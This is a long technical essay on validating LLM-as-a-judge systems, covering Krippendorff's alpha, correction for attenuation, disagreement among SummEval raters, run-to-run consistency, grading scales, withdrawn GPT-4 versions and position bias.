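The jump from 0.47 to 0.68 overstates what a researcher would gain by banning ties, though. People probably call ties on the pairs that are hardest to separate, so leaving those pairs out produces an easier set. Raters who had to choose a winner every time would disagree about many of the close pairs.

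A researcher with an alpha near 0.43 should look at the confusion table before deciding what to do. If the judge's totals for each label differ a lot from the person's, the judge is probably too lenient or too strict. If a few cells contain most of the disagreements, the labels involved may need clearer definitions. With several raters, it also helps to recalculate alpha without each one in turn and to calculate it separately for each label, as Krippendorff suggested in 1980.

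### What 0.43 supports for each use

A judge at this level is a poor choice for grading a single answer when the grade matters. If scores follow a bell curve as above, knowing the judge's score reduces the typical error in predicting a person's score by only about 10%, compared with guessing the average every time. If the grade is pass or fail and both are equally common, the judge and a person will disagree on about 28% of answers. The main exception is when the coefficient is nominal and most disagreements are by one point, as in the human rights study. Those ratings may be good enough if a one-point difference has no consequences.

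Errors matter less when filtering a large dataset, because the filter only has to improve the data on average. Suppose a researcher keeps the 10% of texts that the judge scores highest. A person's scores for those texts will average about 0.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the person had chosen the texts, the average would be 1.75, so the judge achieves 43% of the possible improvement. This may be a good trade, because the judge costs far less than the person.

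The judge is less effective at filtering out bad texts when they are rare. Suppose a person and the judge would each reject 10% of the texts. Deleting the judge's rejects lowers the share of bad texts from 10% to 5.7%, and the person would have kept about half of the deleted texts. This filtering is fine for cleaning training data but far too weak if a single bad text could do serious harm.

These estimates assume that the judge's errors are scattered. Bedemariam and colleagues found that models sometimes rated a summary "completely aligned" in which people had noticed a misaligned quote or incomplete coverage. A filter that keeps "completely aligned" summaries would let those faults through.

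Alpha doesn't show whether the judge and people pass about the same share of texts, which matters most when setting a pass mark. The lenient judge in the example above passes 64 answers out of 100, while the person passes 36. Before using a pass mark, a researcher should compare the two pass rates on a sample and adjust the mark if they differ. Adjusting it can correct the overall pass rate, but many individual decisions may still be wrong.

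An alpha calculated on scores may not hold for pass/fail decisions. Under the bell-curve assumptions, an interval alpha of 0.43 falls to about 0.28 if the pass mark is the median score, because texts just above and just below the mark count as completely different. The judge and the person would make opposite decisions on about 36% of the texts.

A judge with an alpha of 0.43 can work well for comparing two systems, because random errors average out over many items and a constant offset in the judge's scores affects both systems equally. Disagreements about ties leave fewer decisive verdicts, but they don't favour either system if the judge calls ties equally often whichever system is better.

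The main danger in comparing systems is an error that depends on the system, such as the judge favoring one system's style. Alpha over a mixed set of texts won't reveal this, but it is easy to check in the validation data by calculating the average difference between the judge's score and the person's score for each system. An alpha of 0.43 is not much of an obstacle to the comparison if these differences are similar across systems, but even a higher alpha would not make the comparison safe if they vary.

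The type of error also matters more than the coefficient in determining whether a judge's scores are good enough to train another model. Reidsma and Carletta tested this by simulating 3,000 items with known labels and adding coding errors. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the faulty labels, then tested it on the other 1,000 items against both the faulty and the true labels.

When the errors were random, the network learned to ignore them even when kappa was very low. It was more accurate on the true labels than on the faulty ones, so the usual test on the faulty labels underestimated its accuracy. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Testing on the faulty labels then overestimated its accuracy, because it repeated the coder's mistakes. This happened at kappas below about 0.55 when the input predicted the true label very strongly, but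 it could happen even above 0.8 when the input predicted the label only weakly.

At a kappa of 0.43, overuse of a label can therefore inflate the measured accuracy at every strength of relationship that Reidsma and Carletta show, but a model can still learn well if the errors are random. Their network had only one input feature, so the exact values won't carry over to a chatbot trained on a judge's scores. The problem is probably worse for the chatbot, since training it to get higher scores pushes it towards whatever the judge overrates.

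## Disagreement among the human raters

A judge's correlation with human ratings is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. On SummEval, the Qwen2.5-32B judge that Narayanan tested correlated about equally well with the experts' average ratings for consistency (0.605) and relevance (0.594). But one expert's ratings correlated with the average of the other two at 0.934 for consistency and 0.595 for relevance. The judge therefore agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other on relevance, but much less well on consistency.

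### The ceiling on a judge's correlation

Random errors in ratings make a correlation smaller, an effect called attenuation. The errors add to the spread of the scores, but they don't make two sets of scores rise and fall together. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a correction for this:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the judge × reliability of the human ratings)

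To estimate how a judge will perform in use, it makes sense to correct only for the human errors and set the judge's reliability to 1, since anyone who uses the judge gets its errors too. The ceiling on the observed correlation is then √*R*, where *R* is the reliability of the human ratings, and a judge that always gave the true score would reach it. In *Rho-Perfect*, Cumlin (2026) gives a way to estimate this ceiling when some items have noisier ratings than others, and shows that the square of the ceiling estimates the correlation between two repeats of the same rating exercise.

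Take relevance as an example. One expert's ratings have a reliability of 0.453, so by the Spearman-Brown formula the average of three has a reliability of 3 × 0.453 / (1 + 2 × 0.453) = 0.713. The ceiling is √0.713 = 0.84, and the judge's corrected correlation is 0.594/0.84, or about 0.70. The same calculation for all four qualities gives:

| Quality | Judge and experts' average | One expert and the other two | Ceiling | Judge, corrected |
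| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.70 |

After the correction, the judge does best on relevance, the quality on which the experts agree least.

The second and third columns of numbers answer different questions, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) explains. The correlation between one rater and the rest shows what a typical person achieves, and the ceiling shows what a perfect judge would achieve. On relevance the judge has roughly reached the first and is well short of the second. (The comparison with one expert slightly favours the judge, because an average of three experts is less noisy than an average of two. Neither column is the same as the JUDGE-BENCH upper bound, which counts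 a rater's own scores in the average.)

The ceiling also depends on how many people rate each item. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.43, the ceiling is 0.66 with one rater, 0.83 with three and 0.89 with five, so the same judge will look better in a study with more raters per item. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives a similar limit for average opinion scores, and notes that a measure close to the limit probably has little room for real improvement, even if its correlation is well below 1.

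The corrected value can be very unstable when reliability is low. The psychology paper *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. Reporting the observed correlation and the ceiling side by side is safer than reporting the corrected value alone.

The correction also assumes that raters make their errors independently. If they share an error, the formula counts it as reliability.

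### Better judgment or less independence

Fabbri and colleagues report an interval alpha of 0.41 for SummEval's experts in their first round and 0.71 in their second, when they did not rate independently. The crowdworkers, who had only one round, had an alpha of 0.49.

When any two of the three experts' scores differed by more than two points, which on a five-point scale means three or four, the rating was checked again. If two experts were within a point of each other, only the third rechecked; otherwise all three did. In interval alpha, a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap, so revising a fairly small number of scores can raise alpha a lot. Here, disagreement fell from 59% of the level expected by chance to 29%.

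Some of the changes in the experts' scores after the first round probably reflected better judgment. An expert who gives a 1 where two colleagues give a 4 and a 5 may well have missed a sentence or misread the criterion. But seeing that two colleagues agree also gives an expert a reason to move towards their scores, whether or not they are right. Fabbri and colleagues recognised that the set-up could pull scores towards the first-round average, and asked the experts to stay critical and discuss contested cases.

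Alpha would rise under both explanations, so it can't separate them. A better test would have new experts rate the summaries without seeing any scores, then check whether the revised ratings predict the new ones better than the original ratings do. Fabbri and colleagues report no such test. Better judgment seems most plausible for consistency, where an expert can point to a statement that the article doesn't support. Relevance is more a matter of opinion, and the experts still disagreed about it after the second round. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated ordinal alphas of 0.80 for consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance from the released expert ratings.

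The revised ratings may still be the better ones to compare a judge against, since they contain fewer obvious mistakes. But 0.71 is an unfair standard for a judge that never sees anyone else's scores, and 0.41 is a better guide to how well independent experts agree. The ceilings in the table above come from the revised ratings, so they are probably somewhat too high.

Human raters disagree in other datasets too. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All*, a 2024 study of product review summaries, three raters re-evaluated and discussed every score that differed from another rater's by two points or more.

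### Experts and crowdworkers

Before the second round, the crowdworkers agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha. But when Fabbri and colleagues averaged each panel's scores, the correlation between the crowdworkers' averages and the experts' was close to 0.

In their examples, the two panels gave very different scores. One summary of a story about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover contains the phrase "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, because it is badly written but accurate. The crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. Another summary, about a footballer, includes an advert for other articles. The experts gave it an average of 2.3 for relevance, and the crowdworkers gave it 4.4.

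Researchers usually handle this disagreement by using only the expert ratings. *HaRiM+* (2022) justifies this by pointing out that the experts agreed more after they received further instruction following the first round. That is a weak reason if they agreed more partly because they had seen each other's scores.

A judge's measured agreement with humans depends heavily on which panel it is compared with. The gap Narayanan found between the Qwen judge's correlations with the two panels appears on all four qualities. The correlations range from 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average and from 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

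Narayanan checked several possible explanations:

- **The judge is too weak to predict the crowdworkers' ratings.** The experts' average predicted them no better, with correlations of 0.01 to 0.07. Larger versions of the judge didn't help either. From the smallest model to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06.
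- **The crowdworkers' ratings are noise.** Their average has a reliability of about 0.83, which is higher than the experts' for coherence and relevance, partly because there are five crowdworkers and only three experts.
- **The crowdworkers rated overall quality four times.** Fabbri and colleagues suspected this because the crowdworkers' scores for the four qualities were so similar. But the crowdworkers' overall average correlated with the experts' overall average at only 0.07.
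- **The crowdworkers rewarded length.** Their ratings had correlations of between −0.01 and 0.09 with the length of the summary.

Most of what the crowdworkers agreed on has no known source. Their reliability of 0.83 means that about 83% of the variation in their average ratings was shared. The article being summarized explains only 11% to 16% of the variation, compared with 6% expected by chance, and the system that wrote the summary explains about 1%, which is no more than chance.

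Much the same pattern could appear if the released data attached the crowdworkers' scores to the wrong summaries of the right article. There is no direct evidence of this, but Narayanan's main check on the data would not have detected it. That check was to reproduce the published alphas, and alpha stays the same when all five scores move together from one summary to another.

Haldar and Hockenmaier found somewhat more agreement between the panels, with an alpha of up to 0.25 for relevance. That is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.07 between the panels' averages. They describe a version of the dataset with 1,700 summaries instead of 1,600, but 100 extra summaries seem too few to explain the difference.

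An agreement figure depends on the panel of raters as well as the judge. On SummEval, the judge's correlation of 0.55 holds only for the three experts. Correcting for noise does not reveal this problem, because the correction accounts only for reliability, not validity, and both panels are reliable. For coherence, the correction changes the judge's correlation with the crowdworkers only from 0.030 to 0.033.

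Before using a panel's ratings to validate a judge that will compare systems, Narayanan suggests checking whether those ratings differ between systems. If they don't, they are useless for that purpose, but a panel whose ratings do differ may still reward the wrong things. This check takes little effort. A second check, whether two panels disagree, requires separate ratings from both on the same items. Of 13 datasets Narayanan examined, only SummEval was suitable for both checks on individual texts. The DICES datasets also have separate ratings from several groups of people, but all their chatbot replies come from one system, so they can't show whether a group's ratings differ between systems.

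The evidence comes from only one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt. In earlier machine translation work, though, professional translators and crowdworkers also ranked systems quite differently.

### Clear items and disputed items

Even with a single panel, people agree on some items much more than on others. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan and colleagues split several datasets by how certain the human raters were. One of them, MNLI, consists of pairs of sentences. Five people labelled each pair according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The judge was Claude 3 Sonnet, and the researchers compared its most common answer with the most common human one:

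| Items | Share of items | Alpha between people | Alpha between judge and human majority | Judge matches majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Over all items, the judge seems to agree with people slightly more than they agree with each other. But its agreement is higher than the human figure only on the disputed items, and is lower on the clear ones. People often cite overall figures like this to support replacing human raters, although the figures don't show this difference.

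Disputed items make a judge look more reliable than it is, as in the earlier example where three people vote A, A and B. When two people give different answers to a yes/no question, even a coin toss will match one of them. Elangovan and colleagues simulated a judge that answers at random and found that, with enough disputed items, it could appear to agree with people better than they agreed with each other. The comparison in the table also favours the judge because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's answer.

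The gap on the clear items is also exaggerated. The human raters have an alpha of 1.00 on these items only because the researchers selected the ones on which all five agreed. A sixth rater would sometimes disagree.

A fairer method is to take the items on which four people agree and compare both the fifth person and the judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, with those four. The published figures are enough to estimate the result. The four agree on all of the unanimous items and on about a fifth of the items with one dissenter, or 58% + 5% = 63% of the dataset. The fifth person matches them on 58/63 of these, or 92%, and the judge on about 88%. So Claude 3 Sonnet does worse than a person on clear items, but by about 4 percentage points instead of 11.

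The results for GPT-4 are based on much less data. For MT-Bench, Elangovan and colleagues used the verdicts that came with the dataset for three pairs of chatbots, keeping only comparisons with at least three human votes. When their results for the three pairs are added together, GPT-4 matched the human verdict in 40 of 51 unanimous comparisons (78%) and 39 of 59 disputed ones (66%). For one pair, Claude and GPT-3.5, it matched the human verdict less often in unanimous comparisons (8 of 14) than in disputed ones (16 of 21), but these samples are tiny.

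The SummEval analysis used the GPT-4 scores from G-Eval. For relevance, rho between GPT-4 and the median expert was 0.40 when all three experts gave different scores and 0.69 when all three gave the same score. For coherence, the two values were close, at 0.56 and 0.61. A low correlation on relevance may therefore come largely from summaries on which the experts themselves disagreed.

Results are worth reporting separately for items on which the human raters agree and items on which they disagree, because an error on the first kind is usually more serious. Elangovan and colleagues cite medicine as a field where a judge whose ratings contradict a unanimous human rating may have a dangerous flaw.

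### Items with more than one defensible rating

Some items divide people because more than one answer is reasonable. For example, whether a joke is toxic can depend on who is telling it. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forced choice, the usual way of collecting ratings, handles such items badly. It requires the rater to pick one answer, whereas the alternative, a response set, lets the rater mark every answer that seems reasonable.

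Forcing a choice between two labels can make the worse of two judges look better. Suppose people consider 60 of 100 comments clearly harmless and 10 clearly toxic, and think either label is reasonable for the other 30. When forced to choose, they call those 30 harmless. Judge A rates all 100 comments the same way people do, but calls the 30 toxic when forced to choose. Judge B rates the 30 as clearly harmless and also misses 5 of the 10 toxic comments.

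| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with people on forced choices | 70% | 95% |
| Agreement on which comments could reasonably be called toxic | 100% | 65% |

A website that wants to remove every comment that could reasonably be called toxic needs judge A, but it would choose judge B if it relied on a standard validation study.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks with 9 commercial models. In the worst case, the judge chosen by the standard method performed 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets. They also report that on SummEval's fluency ratings, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one common measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo would have increased the error in that estimate by 28 percentage points. On another dataset, the standard method did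 select the best judge.

The researchers asked the models both for a single forced choice and for every answer they would accept, but the existing human datasets contain only forced choices. They therefore tried a range of assumptions about how often people would also have accepted another answer. The models varied widely. On fluency, the chance that a model would also accept the favourable answer after choosing the unfavourable one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. People probably differ from at least some of these models, but the size of the problem in real human ratings is still unknown.

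They first recommend writing instructions that leave less to the rater's judgment, for example by adding a "maybe" option and explaining when to use it. If that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets. These take raters more effort, but in their experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for just 100 items and using them to adjust the rest worked nearly as well.

### Disagreement as error or as information

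One view is that disagreement is error, which researchers should reduce or average away. This is clearly right when the answers are known. *LongEval* (2023) planted errors in summaries and asked people to detect them. Crowdworkers screened for experience and past approval were right 62% of the time, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The crowdworkers' disagreement reflected mistakes rather than different but equally good views of the summaries.

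On this view, a researcher should test raters before hiring them, use several per item and compare the judge with their average. Breaking the task into smaller questions can also improve agreement. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) had people check which individual facts a summary contained, and got an alpha of about 0.76, compared with 0.49 for SummEval's crowdworkers. The datasets differ, so the method may not explain the whole gain. Checking individual facts also can't show whether a summary is coherent.

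Raters may disagree because they want different things from a text or because the item is ambiguous. In those cases, averaging their scores hides disagreement that the researcher needs to know about. Scores of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three 3s, even though only the first set shows disagreement. The recommended practice is to keep every rating, report results separately for groups of raters who may differ, and check whether the judge reproduces both the average and the spread of the human ratings.

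Elangovan and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for disagreement among raters. It groups items by their median human rating, then compares the distribution of all human ratings in each group with the distribution of the judge's ratings. This can expose problems that alpha doesn't show. Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.49 with the experts' median for coherence, close to the experts' own 0.55. But it never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for about a quarter of the summaries. The measure can miss errors on individual texts, so they recommend using it alongside correlations for the items on which people agree.

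Most datasets probably contain both careless errors and real differences of opinion. Researchers can separate them by asking the same people to rate some of the items again a few weeks later. The careless errors will mostly change, while the differences of opinion should mostly remain. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that existing benchmarks lack such repeat ratings and recommend collecting them.

Whether the correction for attenuation makes sense also depends on why the raters disagree. If they disagree because of mistakes, the corrected correlation estimates how well the judge's scores would correlate with error-free ratings. If half of them want short summaries and half want detailed ones, it estimates how well the scores would correlate with a compromise that may suit neither group.

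## Whether the judge agrees with itself

Repeat ratings are much easier to collect from an LLM judge than from people, because a researcher can run the same prompt on the same text many times. The judge's self-consistency is how closely the ratings from those runs agree.

Alpha can measure it if each run counts as a separate rater. Suppose a judge scores four summaries three times:

| Summary | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
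| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the four summaries has three pairs of runs, which makes 12 pairs. The scores differ by one point in four pairs and match in the rest, so with the interval function *D*o is 4/12 = 0.33. Random pairs from the 12 scores have an average squared difference of *D*e = 2.00, so alpha is 1 − 0.33/2.00 = 0.83.

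Some studies instead report the share of texts that get the same score on every run, which is 50% here. Like percent agreement, that figure is not corrected for agreement by chance.

Extra runs make alpha more precise but don't raise it, because it compares runs in pairs. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs and found no significant change.

Noise between runs limits how strongly a judge's scores can correlate with human ratings, just as noise in the human ratings does. If two runs correlate at 0.50, the scores from one run can correlate with human ratings at 0.71 at most.

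### Why the scores change

Most of the variation comes from sampling. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token. If a judge explains its score before giving it, one random choice early in the explanation can lead to a different score.

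Temperature 0 doesn't remove all the variation. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, had GPT-4.1 score 640 student essays five times each at temperature 0. The standard deviation of an essay's total score across the five runs averaged 1.7 points out of 100. The usual explanation is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order can depend on what else the server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks.

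Scores also change with the wording of the prompt. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts, 2025) tested gpt-4-0613 on short descriptions of emotional events. The model rated 21 aspects of each event, such as how pleasant it was, from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings with those of the person who had lived through the event. When the prompt also asked which emotion the person felt, the typical error fell from 1.14 to 0.89 points for whether the event clashed with the person's own standards, but rose from 1.03 to 2.26 for the person's own responsibility.

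An error of 2.26 is larger than answering 3 every time could produce, since that answer is never off by more than 2. The prompt asked for a bare list of numbers in a fixed order, so some numbers may have ended up in the wrong place.

### Repeated runs of open models and GPT-4

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on MT-Bench and on SummaC, a collection of summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the source article. For SummaC they also measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two labels, so guessing scores 50%.

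| Judge | Alpha between runs, MT-Bench | Alpha between runs, SummaC | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

(The accuracies are for SummaC.)

Qwen, the most consistent of the three judges, gave the same MT-Bench verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of comparisons. Two runs picked at random therefore matched at most 74% of the time.

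Haldar and Hockenmaier have only weak evidence for their conclusion that switching off sampling hurts accuracy. The loss compared with a typical single run is 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than single runs tend to vary. Their evidence that a majority vote helps is stronger. The vote added 1.2 to 2.5 points, and for DeepSeek and Qwen it beat even the best single run.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can't improve a judge that doesn't use sampling, because nearly every run gives the same answer. That answer isn't always the verdict the judge would reach most often with sampling. Choosing the most likely token at each step produces one explanation, and most sampled explanations might lead to a different verdict.

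Noise also explains part of the gap between the judges on MT-Bench, where alpha with human raters is 0.24 for Llama and 0.43 for Qwen. Dividing each alpha by the square root of the judge's self-consistency gives a rough estimate of what it would be if the judge's scores were averaged over many runs. If the published values come from single runs, the estimates are 0.46 for Llama and 0.57 for Qwen, which are closer together.

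GPT-4 looks far more consistent in other studies. Ruder and colleagues ran gpt-4-0613 five times on 108 event descriptions with sampling on (temperature 0.7). Rho between runs averaged 0.87 and ranged from 0.67 for how much attention the event required to 0.97 for pleasantness.

They also report that a majority vote over five answers greatly improved accuracy. For pleasantness, the typical error fell from 1.15 points to 0.59. Voting probably can't explain the whole drop, because two runs typically differed by only 0.38 points on pleasantness. The result of a vote and its error should therefore be close to those of any single run.

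The highest figure comes from *Is GPT-4 a reliable rater?* (Hackl, Müller and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 graded 108 answers to macroeconomics questions for content and style at temperature 0. Over ten runs between April and June 2023, the intraclass correlation was 0.999. That is the reliability of the ten runs averaged together, but the reliability of a single run is still extremely high, at about 0.99 when calculated by reversing the Spearman-Brown formula.

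The answers were unusually easy to tell apart. Experts had written them to imitate students' work, and they ranged from a copy of the model solution to nonsense and strings of symbols. If real answers varied half as much and the noise stayed the same, 0.99 would fall to 0.96.

The researchers compared the average of those ten runs with one more run in July, and the published value fell to 0.944. The same conversion gives 0.89, or 0.68 for answers that vary half as much. The spring runs had matched almost perfectly over many weeks, so the model had probably changed. OpenAI announced gpt-4-0613 that June. But the published July results for content and style are identical in every figure, so one set may be a copying error.

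Rerunning GPT-4 on identical text also reveals little about how small changes to the text affect its scores. Hackl and colleagues had the answers rewritten in the style of a rapper, with the aim of keeping the content the same. The average content score barely changed, and they conclude that GPT-4 can separate content from style. But the changes for individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.33 stars out of 5. Either the rewriting altered the content, or GPT-4's content scores are much less stable than the reruns suggest.

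No single factor accounts for the gap between these results and those for the open models. The task matters, since Qwen's alpha was 0.79 on SummaC and 0.56 on MT-Bench. Choosing the better of two chatbot answers, with ties allowed, produces many close calls, which can easily go the other way on the next run. GPT-4's consistency also varies by task. In *Automatically Suggesting Diverse Example Sentences for L2 Japanese Learners* (2025), GPT-4 with nearly all randomness switched off was very consistent about how difficult a sentence was for learners. It was less consistent about how varied the grammar was and which system's sentences were best, even though all the runs took place on the same day.

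Consistency also depends on the model and its settings. On SummaC, Qwen was far more consistent than Llama with the same task and number of runs. None of these studies tested GPT-4 and the open models on the same items, so we can't tell how much of GPT-4's advantage comes from the model.

### Consistent but wrong

A consistent judge can make the same mistake every time. Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's average score over five runs with expert scores for the same 640 essays. They used weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that here weights each disagreement by the square of its size, as interval alpha does.

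| Criterion | Alpha between runs | Weighted kappa with experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Organization | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Vocabulary | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Language use | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Total score | 0.95 | 0.68 |

Noise between runs can't explain the lower values on the right. Even for content, the average of five runs has a reliability of 0.96, so it could correlate at up to 0.98 with perfect human scores. Errors in the expert scores could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. In a second test, two writing tutors agreed at alphas of 0.80 to 0.87 on the four criteria, while the model's weighted kappa with their average was 0.53 to 0.73. The tutors' alphas are imprecise because they come from only 24 essays.

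*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* found a much wider gap between self-consistency and agreement with people for two small open judges. They scored 300 answers from GPT-2, a very weak model, on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave an identical score on all three runs for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. Their Pearson correlations with the average score from nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340.

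The more consistent judge agreed less with people, although two judges are too few to show a trend. LLaMA did worst on maths, where its correlation with people was 0.03 and its average error was 36 points. Human disagreement doesn't explain these results, because the average correlation between two people was 0.967, which is surprisingly high for independent scores on a 100-point scale.

Agreement between different judges can be misleading in the same way. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 analysed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) rated how fully each step of its reasoning covered what the court had said. Alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. Each judge's scores correlated with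 the students' average at a rho of only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

Their results are weak evidence for the second half of that conclusion because the students' average is so noisy. If alpha is treated as a correlation, the average of three students has a reliability of about 0.23, so even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with it. A fourth student would be expected to reach about 0.14, slightly less than the worst of the three judges. The judges may well share a standard that differs from the students', but these ratings can't show it.

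The students' alpha is low partly because their scores covered a narrow range. Nearly all the scores were high, and the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time. The judges' scores were more spread out for answers written without guidance on the legal test, because the judges marked more steps as missing, which counts as a 0. Agreement on those zeros would raise their alpha. The judges lost their advantage on conciseness, where their alpha was 0.08 and the students' was 0.11.

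### Changing the grading scale

A judge that gives a text the same score each time on one scale may still rate it differently on another. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-4o, score texts from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They converted the scores to a common range and used intraclass correlation to measure how closely each model's scores agreed across the three scales. The average correlation was about 0.95 for spotting toxic text but 0.74 for MT-Bench, where GPT-4o reached 0.82 and Mistral-7B 0.48.

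Some of that mismatch would probably appear even between two runs on the same scale, because the models ran at a temperature of 1.

Twelve graduate students also scored 150 of the items on every scale. The agreement between people and models, again as an intraclass correlation, was:

| Scale | Average person and average model | Average person and GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.816 |
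| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.760 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.810 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale works best overall. Its lead over the 0–100 scale is too small to matter. When they reran two of the models at four temperatures, Gemini's agreement with people on the 0–100 scale varied between 0.70 and 0.78 with no clear pattern. The lead over the 0–10 scale is more convincing because it appeared for both models at all four temperatures.

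However, the 0–10 scale may have done badly because of the human raters. Reliability among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on the 0–10, but hardly changed among the six women. The men's agreement with the models also fell about three times as much as the women's. A few men who used the 0–10 scale differently could have produced much of the result, and the reruns can't rule this out because they all used the same human scores.

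The best scale also depends on the task. It was 0–10 for MT-Bench, though that could easily be chance, since each benchmark had only 25 items. A researcher is better off testing two or three scales on their own human-rated sample than adopting 0–5 because of this study. Using one scale throughout matters more, because scores from different scales aren't interchangeable even after conversion.

### Withdrawn versions

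Choosing a fixed scale and prompt doesn't help if the model behind them disappears. OpenAI's lists of model shutdowns cover every version of GPT-4 that researchers have commonly used as a judge:

| Version | Shutdown date | Studies that used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 | Zheng and colleagues; Shen and colleagues |
| gpt-4-1106-preview, gpt-4-0125-preview | 26 March 2026 | |
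| gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 | Ruder and colleagues |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 23 October 2026 | Ibrahim and colleagues |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 23 October 2026 | Bavaresco and colleagues |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 January 2027 | |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 January 2027 | Bai and colleagues; Samway and colleagues |

As of December 2026, only the models in the last two rows are still available. OpenAI gave three months' notice for these, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. It may offer some customers continued access on dedicated capacity.

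Model names without a date add to the confusion, because "gpt-4-turbo" is only a pointer to a dated version. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that a shutdown announcement listed the pointer but not the dated version it refers to.

Once a judge model is shut down, nobody can repeat an old validation of it, although this doesn't make the validation wrong. Researchers can still reanalyse the judge's saved scores, as Haldar and Hockenmaier did with GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench. But if the original study saved only one run, they can no longer measure the judge's self-consistency.

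OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on both the old model and its replacement and compare the outputs before switching. For a judge, that comparison also needs human ratings, because the newer judge may be right when the two disagree. The human-rated sample is more useful than the agreement figure calculated from it, because researchers can reuse the sample to test each new judge.

If one judge scored last year's system and another scored this year's, the difference between the scores combines a change in the systems with a change in the judge. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the old system's texts and scoring them again with the new judge. Using an open model avoids the problem of shutdowns, because researchers can keep a copy and run the same version for as long as the study needs it.

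## Systematic biases of model judges

Repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that a judge makes every time. To find one, researchers usually change something that has no bearing on quality, such as the order of two answers, and check whether the verdict changes too. This needs no human ratings, but it only works for features that researchers can change without changing anything else. They can't easily change an answer's author while keeping its text the same, so the evidence on whether judges favour their own writing is much less clear.

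### Position

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by having GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, which gave 80 pairs of similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
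| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

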